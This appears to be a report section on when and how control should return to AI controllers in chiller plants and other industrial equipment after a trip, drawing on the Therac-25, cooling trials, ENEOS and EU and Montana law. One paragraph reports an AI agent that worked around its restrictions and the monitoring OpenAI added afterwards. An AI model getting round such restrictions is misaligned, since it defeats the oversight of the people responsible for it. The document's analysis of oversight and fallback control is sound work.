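Many of the exits were justified. In the successor's trial, missing calibrations and expired sensors accounted for 0.5 of the 1.2 exits per week. Automatic control shouldn't rely on such sensors, but the user still had to calibrate or replace them, and about a quarter of all exits happened at night. An operator may likewise leave an AI controller off because restoring it is inconvenient, even when the trips are justified.

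Unlike plant operators, pump users carry the equipment all day, benefit from it personally and have no supervisor or shift handover. They also have more work to do when automatic mode is off, whereas a chiller plant's fallback controller needs little attention. A plant operator therefore has less reason to restore the AI controller and might leave it off for longer. But an employer can train operators and notice when the controller is off. The pump data are therefore evidence that people abandon automation that is troublesome to restore, but the percentages don't apply to plants. The studies counted exits and hours of use and didn't record investigations, so they also can't show whether people check for faults before resuming.

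### Remedies

Reducing the number of spurious trips is the most promising remedy. It gives operators less practice at resuming without thought and less reason to abandon the controller. It also has the best evidence, although the insulin pump comparison can't isolate its effect. If the chiller plant's daily trip came from a bad limit, correcting the limit would do more than asking the operator to be careful each of the 90 times.

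A trip that seems spurious may have a real cause. The Therac-20 contained the same software error as its successor, the Therac-25 in Tyler, but its independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students arrived, then stopped for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing settings triggered the error. Fitting less sensitive fuses would have removed the protection and hidden the evidence. An owner should therefore explain a recurring trip before loosening the limit.

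Reducing trips can also make people more complacent about those that remain. In the 1993 experiment, steady reliability made people worse at noticing failures. An operator who sees one trip a year won't have formed a habit of dismissing trips, but may have forgotten how to investigate one. A short written procedure that opens on the screen after a trip would help the operator remember.

A clear display of the first cause would also help. One fault often sets off several alarms, and an operator who sees only the latest may investigate a consequence instead of the cause. For example, a failed pump may reduce the flow, which raises the temperature and trips the AI controller. If the system records the order of events, it can show "pump 2 stopped" at the top instead of "temperature high". In Tyler, the only explanation at the machine was that Malfunction 54 meant a "dose input 2" error. An AECL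 technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low, two faults that call for very different responses.

Clearer wording wouldn't have been enough, because the machine also displayed a false underdose. A message such as "underdose, treatment incomplete" would have been easier to understand, but it would have made pressing P seem even more reasonable. When the physicist reproduced the fault, his own instrument also read too low because its sensor saturated. It showed about 804 rads, but he later established that the dose was above 4,000. The display should therefore show the measurement behind the message and, where possible, a second measurement from a different instrument.

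Asking for a stated reason is easy, but there is little evidence that it makes people check. The Therac-25 shows how a similar requirement can become a formality. Operators originally set up the machine in the treatment room and then retyped the settings at the console so that the computer could compare the two. They complained that this took too long, and AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key. The computer could still display "verified", but an operator could now complete the entries by pressing the key repeatedly. If an AI controller's re-engagement screen has a box for the reason, operators under pressure will probably type "spurious" or choose the first item in the list.

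The owner can make the question harder to answer without looking. After a trip on high water temperature, the system could ask for a reading from the local thermometer and hide its own value until the operator had entered one. Taking the reading requires a visit to the plant, and the system can compare it with its own value. An operator could still invent a plausible number, so this works only if a supervisor occasionally checks the answers. The visit also takes time, so the owner should require a reading only after trips where it could affect the decision.

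A second person may not be much more careful than the first. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, affects teams as well as individuals. Two people can also share a false belief. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn after treatment in December 1985, the hospital's staff didn't suspect an overdose, partly because AECL had claimed that recent changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A colleague who believes the AI controller's trips are always spurious will approve re-engagement as readily as an operator who believes the same. A second person is more useful if they have separate evidence, such as the independent records that staff examine in a nuclear plant's post-trip review.

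A limit on resets, like the one for burners, protects people only if it is low enough, and where one more attempt can seriously injure someone, it has to be zero. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions on the Therac-25 suspend treatment, so that nobody could resume by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. Even a limit of three wouldn't have prevented the second exposure at Yakima.

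AECL's later plans came closer to this. In June 1986, it proposed to make all 64 numbered malfunctions suspend treatment and to add a circuit that would stop the beam after a single high pulse. Only administrative staff could reset the circuit. By December, AECL wanted to keep the one-key resume for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults, but the US Food and Drug Administration insisted on a suspend because it regarded those signals as safety interlocks. AECL agreed later that month. It hadn't installed the changes when the January 1987 accident happened, and its quality assurance manager said they would have prevented it. A chiller plant could similarly allow quick re-engagement after a brief network failure but require a supervisor's approval after the AI controller had driven a pressure to its limit.

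Every step that makes careless re-engagement harder also makes operators more likely to leave a sound controller off. If the owner requires a site visit, a written reason and a second signature after every lost data packet, the AI controller may be off for much of the year. A reminder can reduce this risk. For example, it could show the next shift that the controller has been off for eight hours, with options to investigate, restore it or leave it off until a stated time. It should also show any unresolved cause of the trip, so that it doesn't prompt operators to re-engage the controller without checking.

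The owner can also measure whether operators check. If the log shows that they usually re-engage the AI controller within 15 seconds of a trip, they can't have inspected the plant. A longer delay doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been busy elsewhere. To test this directly, the owner could introduce a harmless fault, such as a false offset on one sensor that the safety trips don't use, and see whether the operator finds it before re-engaging. If operators found five out of 20 such faults, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%. Even that rough estimate would be better than assuming that operators always check. The tests might also keep operators alert, because they would no longer expect every trip to be spurious.

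## Returning control to an AI controller that learns

An operator may investigate a trip thoroughly and still re-engage a different controller from the one that tripped. Developers may retrain an AI controller every day, whereas a conventional controller stays the same until someone changes its settings. In the cooling trials run by DeepMind, Google and Trane, Luo and colleagues describe both the switch that gave the AI controller its authority and the daily changes to its model.

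### The switch in the cooling trials

The trials took place at a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, the Sequence of Operations ran the plant by default. Once the AI controller was ready, it began sending recommendations, but the building management system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch.

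The AI controller gave up control when it produced no action, and lost it automatically if it broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount. The AI team and Trane could also disable it by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. It had 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, so there were many ways for it to trip.

Luo and colleagues write that "in this case" Trane had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume. The phrase follows a sentence about disabling the controller by hand, so it is unclear whether it also applies to automatic trips. If it doesn't, a controller that found no permitted action at 10:00 might have found one at 10:05 and resumed by itself, with the contradictory limits still in place. The team discovered some bad sensor data by noticing that the AI controller had lost control, which suggests that some trips lasted a while, although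 a log would also have shown short ones. The trials are therefore a clear precedent for manual re-engagement only for cases where someone has switched the AI controller off by hand.

The AI controller also took over about 45 times at each site in planned handovers, because the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days during each three-month trial. The team calculated the savings of about 9% and 13% by comparing only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They excluded the first two hours after every handover because the plant was still showing the effects of the previous controller. For the same reason, if an operator re-engages an AI controller and sees an hour of good readings, they may be partly due to the fallback controller.

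The savings grew as the trials went on. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the model had more data, because they had fixed software faults, or because cooler weather left more room for improvement. They couldn't test individual changes, because each test would have required running two versions for long enough to cover a range of conditions. An owner who has just changed a model after a trip is in a worse position, because they may have only a day to decide whether the change worked.

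### What can change before the controller returns

The team retrained the model daily on the data collected up to that day. Suppose the AI controller trips at 10 p.m., the retraining program runs at midnight, and an operator arrives at 6 a.m. The operator reads the log of the model that was running at the time of the trip, but re-engages the model retrained at midnight.

The new model probably hasn't learned much from the trip. Luo and colleagues got about 10,000 training examples from a month of operation, one for every five minutes. If a trip follows 40 minutes of rising pressure, those minutes provide eight examples, or less than 0.1% of the month's data. Phan and colleagues' Simplex design, by contrast, retrains its controller specifically on the mistakes that led the system to take control away from it. Ordinary retraining could still change how the model behaves in other situations,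 particularly if it starts from new random weights each time.

Retraining can also do harm if a faulty sensor caused the trip, because the false readings go into the training data. The cooling team removed faulty data that it couldn't repair, but someone has to find the fault before the retraining program runs.

A long absence can also deprive the AI controller of useful training data. The Sequence of Operations keeps making the same choices, so its data show little about what other choices would do. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the AI controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the Sequence of Operations. Under that policy, an AI controller that is out for a month gets no new training data, while the plant and the weather keep changing. If the owner trains it on the fallback controller's data instead, it may learn less about the effects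 of its own actions.

Repairs can make a model wrong even if nobody retrains it. At times in the trials, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. Suppose the controller then trips for some other reason, and a technician finds and corrects the miscalibrated chiller sensor. If the same model returns and sets the chiller to 47°F again, the water in the pipe will be 2°F over the limit. The technician was right to correct the sensor, but someone also has to tell the people responsible for the model about the change.

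### A fault that ordinary tests missed

Early in the project, the model often ignored the proposed setpoints and predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone. Its average prediction error didn't reveal this fault, because the Sequence of Operations had rarely varied the setpoints and the predictions were therefore accurate on the historical data. But the fault made the model useless for control, which requires comparing the effects of different setpoints.

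Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one input at a time. They knew that running two chillers instead of one used more energy at a load of 200 tons (one ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW) but less at 800 tons. They could therefore take a low-load case with two chillers, change the number to one, and check whether the model's predicted energy use fell. They collected a few dozen such relationships from engineers and past data. For each one, they measured how far the model's response was from the expected one, then scaled the errors to make different quantities comparable and averaged them. That average became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

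To correct the fault, they reduced the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used separate parts of the network for different groups of predictions. The model's predictions then responded to actions much more as they should, but their average error sometimes increased. They accepted this because predicting the effects of actions correctly mattered more. The model still couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, which was one reason for training only on the AI controller's own data.

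A fix after a trip can have side effects. If engineers retrain a model to stop it from running too few tower fans, it may also set different pump flows. The operator therefore needs to know what else the fix changed, as well as whether the model now passes the case that tripped it.

### What current operators report

The trials are several years old, and companies have since run AI controllers for much longer. The best-known example is a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The controller's supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after almost a year of field testing. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that the controller has now run for more than four years without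 model-related problems.

Unlike the chiller controllers, this one sets two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes. ENEOS first trained the model on a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The model began controlling the valves directly only after this review, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active.

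Operators can stop the AI controller and return to conventional control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes plant staff who say that operators telephoned several times during the first 35 days of AI control to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't expected. Neither Yokogawa's account nor Control Global's explains who may restore AI control after a stop, or what that person must check. Staff must have restored it many times, since Control Global mentions regular shutdowns and maintenance.

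Operators here also have a stronger reason to restore the AI controller quickly than operators in a chiller plant do. Steam use is about 40% lower under the AI controller than it was under manual control, and without it the operators may have to go back to adjusting the valves themselves.

ENEOS changes the model in separate versions. One went into service in April 2022, after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Staff who were building a later version told Yokogawa that they could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work. This is much easier to manage than daily retraining, which would produce about 90 versions in three months.

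Data centres provide more examples of AI control but hardly any more detail about how operators return control to the AI. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with cooling energy savings of 14% to 21% and no broken constraints. Such results are still unusual. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployments hasn't kept pace with the algorithms. IEEE Spectrum reports that DataBank, which has 73 data centres, has scheduled AI for cooling only tentatively, for late 2026.

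Vendors mostly describe how AI control begins. Siemens tells customers to let its cooling software learn before enabling autonomous control. A data-centre operator's log published by Phaidra, which sells AI control, describes keeping the AI controller's setpoints well inside the range the customer's contract allowed for the first few months. The closest thing to a rule about returning control is in *Deployment Concern*, from the small company ClimaMind, which says that its system should record "re-enable decisions", operator overrides and lost connections when the data are available. Such a record would at least show who restored the controller and when.

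Distrust of AI may be one reason for this caution. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute much of the fall to awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to explain.

OpenAI has published a more detailed account of returning control to a software agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after it worked around restrictions in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI built new tests from those incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of single actions. It then replayed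 a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that those they missed were of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The monitor can also pause a session, and the user then decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI is reporting on its own model, but it describes what changed before the return, which the industrial accounts don't.

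### A procedure for re-engagement

No published account gives a complete procedure for returning control to a learned controller after a trip. The table lists steps that companies and researchers have described, mostly for first deployment, along with a proposal for using them after a trip.

| Step | What others have done or planned | Proposal after a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and identify the model version | Luo and colleagues tested new models before deploying them; ENEOS can go back to its current version | Suspend retraining at the trip, and show the operator what has changed since |
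| Replay the trip | OpenAI replayed earlier cases before restoring access | Give the recorded measurements to the old version and then to the new one |
| Run the model without authority | Luo and colleagues regularly compared the AI controller's decisions with those of the Sequence of Operations | Check its proposals and predictions while the fallback controller runs the plant |
| Match outputs before transfer | Gamble and Gao listed smooth transfer as a safety mechanism | Start from the fallback controller's setpoints, and pass on its timers as well |
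| Restore authority in stages | Phaidra's customer began with narrow limits; ENEOS began with recommendations only | Repeat a shorter version of the first deployment |

The version should include everything that affects what the AI controller does: the model's weights, the list of inputs, the constraints and the program that turns setpoints into commands to the equipment. Luo and colleagues report that this program was improved several times during one trial. An operator who sees only a model number could miss such a change. The record should also list sensors recalibrated since the last training run, so that the 47°F setpoint doesn't surprise the operator.

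A frozen model may suit the plant less well each week. The owner can let a copy keep retraining, as long as the copy can't take control without passing the remaining steps.

### Replaying the trip

The replay should start with the version that tripped. If that version doesn't reproduce its recorded proposals, either the recording is incomplete or someone has identified the wrong version, and a good result from the new version means little.

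The cooling controller picked its candidate actions partly at random, and 5% of the time it tried an uncertain but promising action to gather data. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. Replaying its decisions exactly therefore requires the random numbers as well as the measurements. OpenAI similarly notes that its replayed model wouldn't necessarily repeat the same action, partly because the company couldn't reconstruct the original environment perfectly.

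A recording can show whether the new version would make the same first mistake, but not what would happen next, because the later measurements are the plant's response to the old version's setpoints. For that, engineers need a simulator, which Luo and colleagues didn't have. Zhang and colleagues built a digital twin of a data centre's cooling system, which is a simulator that engineers keep matched to the real plant with current data. After calibration, its average errors on six quantities, such as chiller power and return water temperature, ranged from 0.5% to 2.9%. In their design, the simulator tests each proposed action before it reaches the equipment, and an expert may then approve the action, change it or choose a more conservative controller. They tested the control policies only in the simulator, where the best one reduced energy use by 4.09%.

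Even an accurate simulator may leave out the cause of the trip, such as the blocked cooling tower. Engineers can first check the simulator by giving it the setpoints from before the trip. If the simulated pressure doesn't rise as the real pressure did, something in the plant has changed.

To catch side effects, the engineers should also replay earlier trips and repeat the one-input-at-a-time tests. A new version that passes the latest case but fails an older one isn't ready to resume control.

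### Running the model without authority

In shadow mode, the AI controller receives live measurements and calculates setpoints, but the plant doesn't use them. *LC-Opt* (2025), which describes a simulated test environment for data-centre cooling, proposes running the controller in shadow mode first, then giving it supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant. The setup in the cooling trials allowed shadow mode, because the AI controller could send recommendations before anyone flipped the switch.

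The number of clean proposals gives a rough limit on how often the controller might still go wrong. If n independent proposals include no bad ones, the rate of bad proposals is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. At one proposal every five minutes, a clean eight-hour night gives 96 proposals, which is consistent with as many as nine bad ones a day. A clean full day lowers that limit to three a day, and a clean week lowers it to about three a week. The true limits are higher, because successive proposals made in the same weather are far from independent.

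A night of shadow running costs nothing extra if the plant is waiting for an operator anyway. In the earlier chiller example, a week of it costs €1,680 in lost savings, more than three times the €500 benefit of a careful check. Shadow running is therefore good for finding gross faults, but an owner can seldom afford to continue it long enough to rule out rare ones.

Shadow mode also doesn't show the effects of the AI controller's proposals, because the plant doesn't carry them out. If a cooling tower is blocked, the fallback controller runs enough fans to keep its pressure normal, so the AI controller's proposal to run fewer may look like a harmless way to save money.

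A better test is to have the model predict the effect of the fallback controller's current actions. With the tower blocked, a model trained on a clean tower should predict a lower pressure than the sensors measure, which would show that the plant has changed. A model whose predictions don't depend on the control actions might also pass this test, as the early cooling model did on historical data, so the one-input-at-a-time tests are still necessary.

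### Handing over in stages

Like a fieldbus block, the AI controller should start from the setpoints already in use and then change them gradually. If the fallback controller holds the chilled water at 44°F and the AI controller would set it to 47°F, a limit of half a degree every five minutes spreads the change over half an hour.

Some values, such as whether a chiller is on or off, can't change gradually. In the trials, no chiller was supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours. Suppose the fallback controller starts a chiller at 1:30 p.m. and the AI controller takes over at 2:00. If the AI controller counts only its own commands, it might stop the chiller at once. To avoid this, it needs the fallback controller's timers as well as its setpoints.

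The owner can then widen the AI controller's authority in steps. For example, the controller might stay within 1°F of the fallback controller's setpoints for the first day and within 3°F for the next two. Its deliberate experiments would stay off until it has its full range back. Each step should last well beyond the two hours in which the previous controller's effects are still visible. Each step should also include some of the conditions in which the trip occurred. If the controller tripped on a humid afternoon, running well on a cool night is little evidence that the problem is fixed.

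Narrowing the range of every setpoint is usually safer than letting the AI controller set only a few, because it chooses their values to work together. But narrow limits can conflict, as some did in the trials, so engineers should first test the temporary limits in the replay to check that the controller always has a permitted action.

Another possible first stage is to have operators enter each recommendation by hand, as ENEOS did. This suited ENEOS's plant because the operators were already adjusting the valves every 15 minutes. In a chiller plant with new setpoints every five minutes, operators would probably start accepting them without checking them.

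Using the full procedure after every trip would be excessive. If a network link fails for 20 minutes and the model is unchanged when the link recovers, the operator needs only to confirm the version and match the outputs. But if the retraining program has run in the meantime, the operator should restore the version that was running before the failure and leave the new one for a planned change.

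## What law and official guidance say about restoring AI control

Adopting such a procedure is largely voluntary for an owner. The main laws and official guidance on AI in industrial equipment cover taking control away from an AI system much more fully than giving it back.

### Guidance for critical infrastructure

The most relevant guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies wrote the guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, but their examples include building management systems, so the advice also suits a chiller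 plant.

The agencies ask for "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" in every process that uses AI. They also want owners to set "thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when the AI's outputs fall below a safety threshold. Together, these mechanisms and thresholds would give an owner a fallback trip.

The guidance has no rule on how the AI system regains control after such a trip. In the closest passage, the agencies recommend that contracts with equipment suppliers specify when AI features "can be disabled or enabled, with control given to the operator". An owner could use such a clause to stop a supplier's software from re-enabling itself. But the passage doesn't distinguish switching a feature on for the first time from restoring it after a trip. When the agencies mention restoration, they mean restoring a system from a backup.

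Some other advice from CISA and its partners would help an owner who wants manual re-engagement. Where AI is updating control logic, they suggest using "state changes" as points for human intervention, and returning from fallback is a state change. They also want the log to identify the AI separately from any user, which would show whether an operator or a program had restored control.

The omission may reflect the kind of AI the agencies had in mind. Both of their worked examples are about predictive maintenance, where AI forecasts equipment failures. In one, the system can only read the plant's data, so it has no control to restore. The agencies also discuss AI that controls equipment directly, but mainly to recommend limiting it unless a human is in the loop.

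The guidance has been available since 3 December 2025. It is voluntary, so an owner breaks no rule by ignoring it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its rule on human oversight covers only high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops the system in a safe state. In a chiller plant, the AI controller could halt while the Sequence of Operations kept the chillers running.

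Article 14 has no rule on resuming after a stop, but it requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". If an operator pressed the stop button at 10:00 and the AI controller took over again by itself at 10:05, that decision would have lasted five minutes. A cautious provider would therefore latch a manual stop, so that the AI controller stays off until a person re-engages it. The same reasoning doesn't extend to an automatic fallback trip, because no person has decided to stop using the system.

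Article 14 requires human confirmation when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The article sets no similar condition for returning control to an AI system.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already come under EU safety law. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) that the original date of August 2026 was impractical, partly because the technical standards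 for showing compliance weren't going to be ready.

Article 14 will probably never apply to many AI controllers. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI that serves as a safety component. An AI controller that picks efficient setpoints while separate layers protect the plant is hard to describe as a safety component.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) comes closer to a rule on re-engagement. It sets requirements for manufacturers and replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A chiller fits its definition of machinery because it has a powered drive and moving parts. Several machines can count as one if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole".

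Under the regulation, a machine may start only through "voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose". The same rule applies to restarting after any stoppage and to "a significant change in the operating conditions". That last phrase could cover re-engaging an AI controller after a trip to a fallback controller that kept the machine running. If a robot runs much faster under its AI controller than under its fallback, re-engaging the AI controller would change the operating conditions significantly, and a person would have to command it. If a chiller plant's water stays at 44°F through the handover, the change is harder to call significant. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "significant change".

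As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may restart or change its operating conditions "without intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation". AI-controlled machines normally run in automatic mode, so the exception will often matter more than the rule. A manufacturer who wants automatic return must show that it creates no hazard, which is close to the test for automatic restart in ISO 13849-1.

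Other provisions apply to particular events:

| Event | Requirement | Effect on the AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| A network link fails and recovers | Neither the failure nor the recovery may lead to a hazardous situation | It may return automatically, but not with a dangerous jump in settings |
| An operator selects the fallback controller as the operating mode | The selected mode overrides all others except the emergency stop | It stays out until the selection changes |
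| The two modes need different protective measures or work procedures | The selector must lock in each position, or another method must restrict certain functions to certain operators | The owner can control who re-engages it |
| The model learns while it is out of service | The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation | The manufacturer has to rule out dangerous retraining before it returns |

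The regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines that learn. Their control systems must keep them within their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. These requirements still apply after re-engagement, so they limit what a wrongly restored AI controller can do, but they don't determine who may restore it.

The machine must be able to log safety-related decisions and keep those data for a year, and to keep a record of new versions of safety software for five years. Both records exist solely so that manufacturers can show authorities that the machine complies, which limits their use to an operator. A separate provision requires the machine to identify, in an easily accessible form, the software it needs to operate safely. This would let an operator notice that the model had changed overnight, if the model counts as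 necessary for safety. The manufacturer may argue that it doesn't if separate trips protect the plant.

The most specific rule about what a person must know is a European Union rule that applies only to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a warehouse. A remote supervisor may start the machine only when they "can see directly or indirectly the machine's movement and working area" and its protective devices are working. The supervisor therefore needs a source of information beyond a screen of normal readings, which could be a camera. The machine must not operate if its supervisory function is off.

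Under the Digital Omnibus, AI in machinery also no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, explains that the European Commission will instead set AI requirements for machinery in a delegated act. The Commission adopts such laws under powers from Parliament and the member states. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide, the Commission must carry over the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. The new requirements must apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. For the first year and a half after January 2027, manufacturers will therefore have only the Machinery Regulation's own provisions to follow.

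### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

As first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) covered critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. It would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to test a policy for continuing without the AI, including a fallback mechanism, and review that policy every year. Even this version had no rule on returning control to the AI afterward.

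Legislators dropped those duties before they passed the bill. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the deployer only has to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The act sets no deadline for the policy and doesn't require it to cover stopping or restoring the AI. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

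The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, and it took effect at once. The duty is now section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). Montana Free Press' legislative tracker page, *Senate Bill 212* (2025), still gives the bill's old purpose, "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which is much stricter than the law itself.

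The duty also applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define "consequential decision", so it is unclear whether choosing a hospital's chilled-water temperature would qualify.

The rest of the act could make a stricter state rule harder to adopt. It requires government restrictions on the use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. An owner might challenge a Montana agency's ban on automatic return to AI control as a restriction on how they use their own software, though a court could find that the act doesn't apply or that the ban meets this test.

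### Road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars and other motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules. One of these, UN Regulation 157, sets a re-engagement rule for automated lane keeping, where the car steers and controls its own speed on certain roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop, then switches off. Under the text adopted in 2020, the driver can't reactivate it until they have turned the engine off and started it again.

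Even without such a manoeuvre, the lane-keeping system activates only when the driver deliberately turns it on. The driver must also be seated with the belt fastened, and the system must pass a self-check. In industrial terms, this is manual re-engagement with permissives, plus a lockout after the most serious kind of trip.

Restarting the engine doesn't require the driver to investigate anything, but it can still be good evidence that the cause of the stop is gone. If the car stopped because the driver had fallen asleep, a driver who turns the engine off and on again is evidently awake. The restart is much weaker evidence if a dirty sensor caused the stop, so safety then depends on the system's own check. Regulators could write such a specific rule because every car with the system has a driver who can act on the spot, whereas a plant with an AI controller may have nobody within an hour's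 drive.

### Whether other safety standards fill the gap

The lack of a rule outside road vehicles may be deliberate, with legislators and agencies leaving the return of control to each industry's safety standards. CISA and its partners note that each infrastructure sector "has its own safety states and procedures" and ask owners to add AI failures to their existing safety processes. Similarly, the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk regime to avoid two overlapping sets of rules.

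This division of work is sensible because the right condition for re-engagement depends on the equipment. A general rule strict enough for a robot cell would require an inspection at a chiller plant after every lost data packet, and loosening it to suit the plant could get someone killed in the robot cell. The committees behind ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61511 understand these differences far better than a legislature does, and their standards already include rules for resets.

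However, those rules cover resets, not re-engagement after a fallback trip. An engineer could comply fully with both standards and still let the AI controller return automatically a minute later.

The agencies' own guidance also weakens the case for legislators leaving the question to sector standards. It lists a "Lack of OT-Oriented AI Standards" (OT is operational technology) among the challenges for owners, because current international standards mostly suit ordinary information technology. Unfinished standards were also one of the reasons for the delay to the AI Act.

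When a safety trip stops the equipment, the owner can follow detailed rules that apply whether or not AI was in control. When a trip disconnects only the AI controller and the equipment runs on fallback control, the closest thing to a general rule is the Machinery Regulation's clause on changed operating conditions, which applies only to machinery. The owner of a chemical plant or a water network can therefore let the AI resume control automatically without breaching any specific provision of the laws and guidance covered in this section.

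That freedom does little harm where a mistaken return only wastes some energy and the plant's own trips still work. It is harder to defend where the AI controller could injure someone before those trips act. The Commission could narrow the gap in its delegated act on machinery. Copying Article 14 alone would give manufacturers another rule about stopping rather than restoring AI control. The act could also specify when returning control to a self-evolving system counts as a significant change in operating conditions, and what the manufacturer must show before the machine may make that change by itself.
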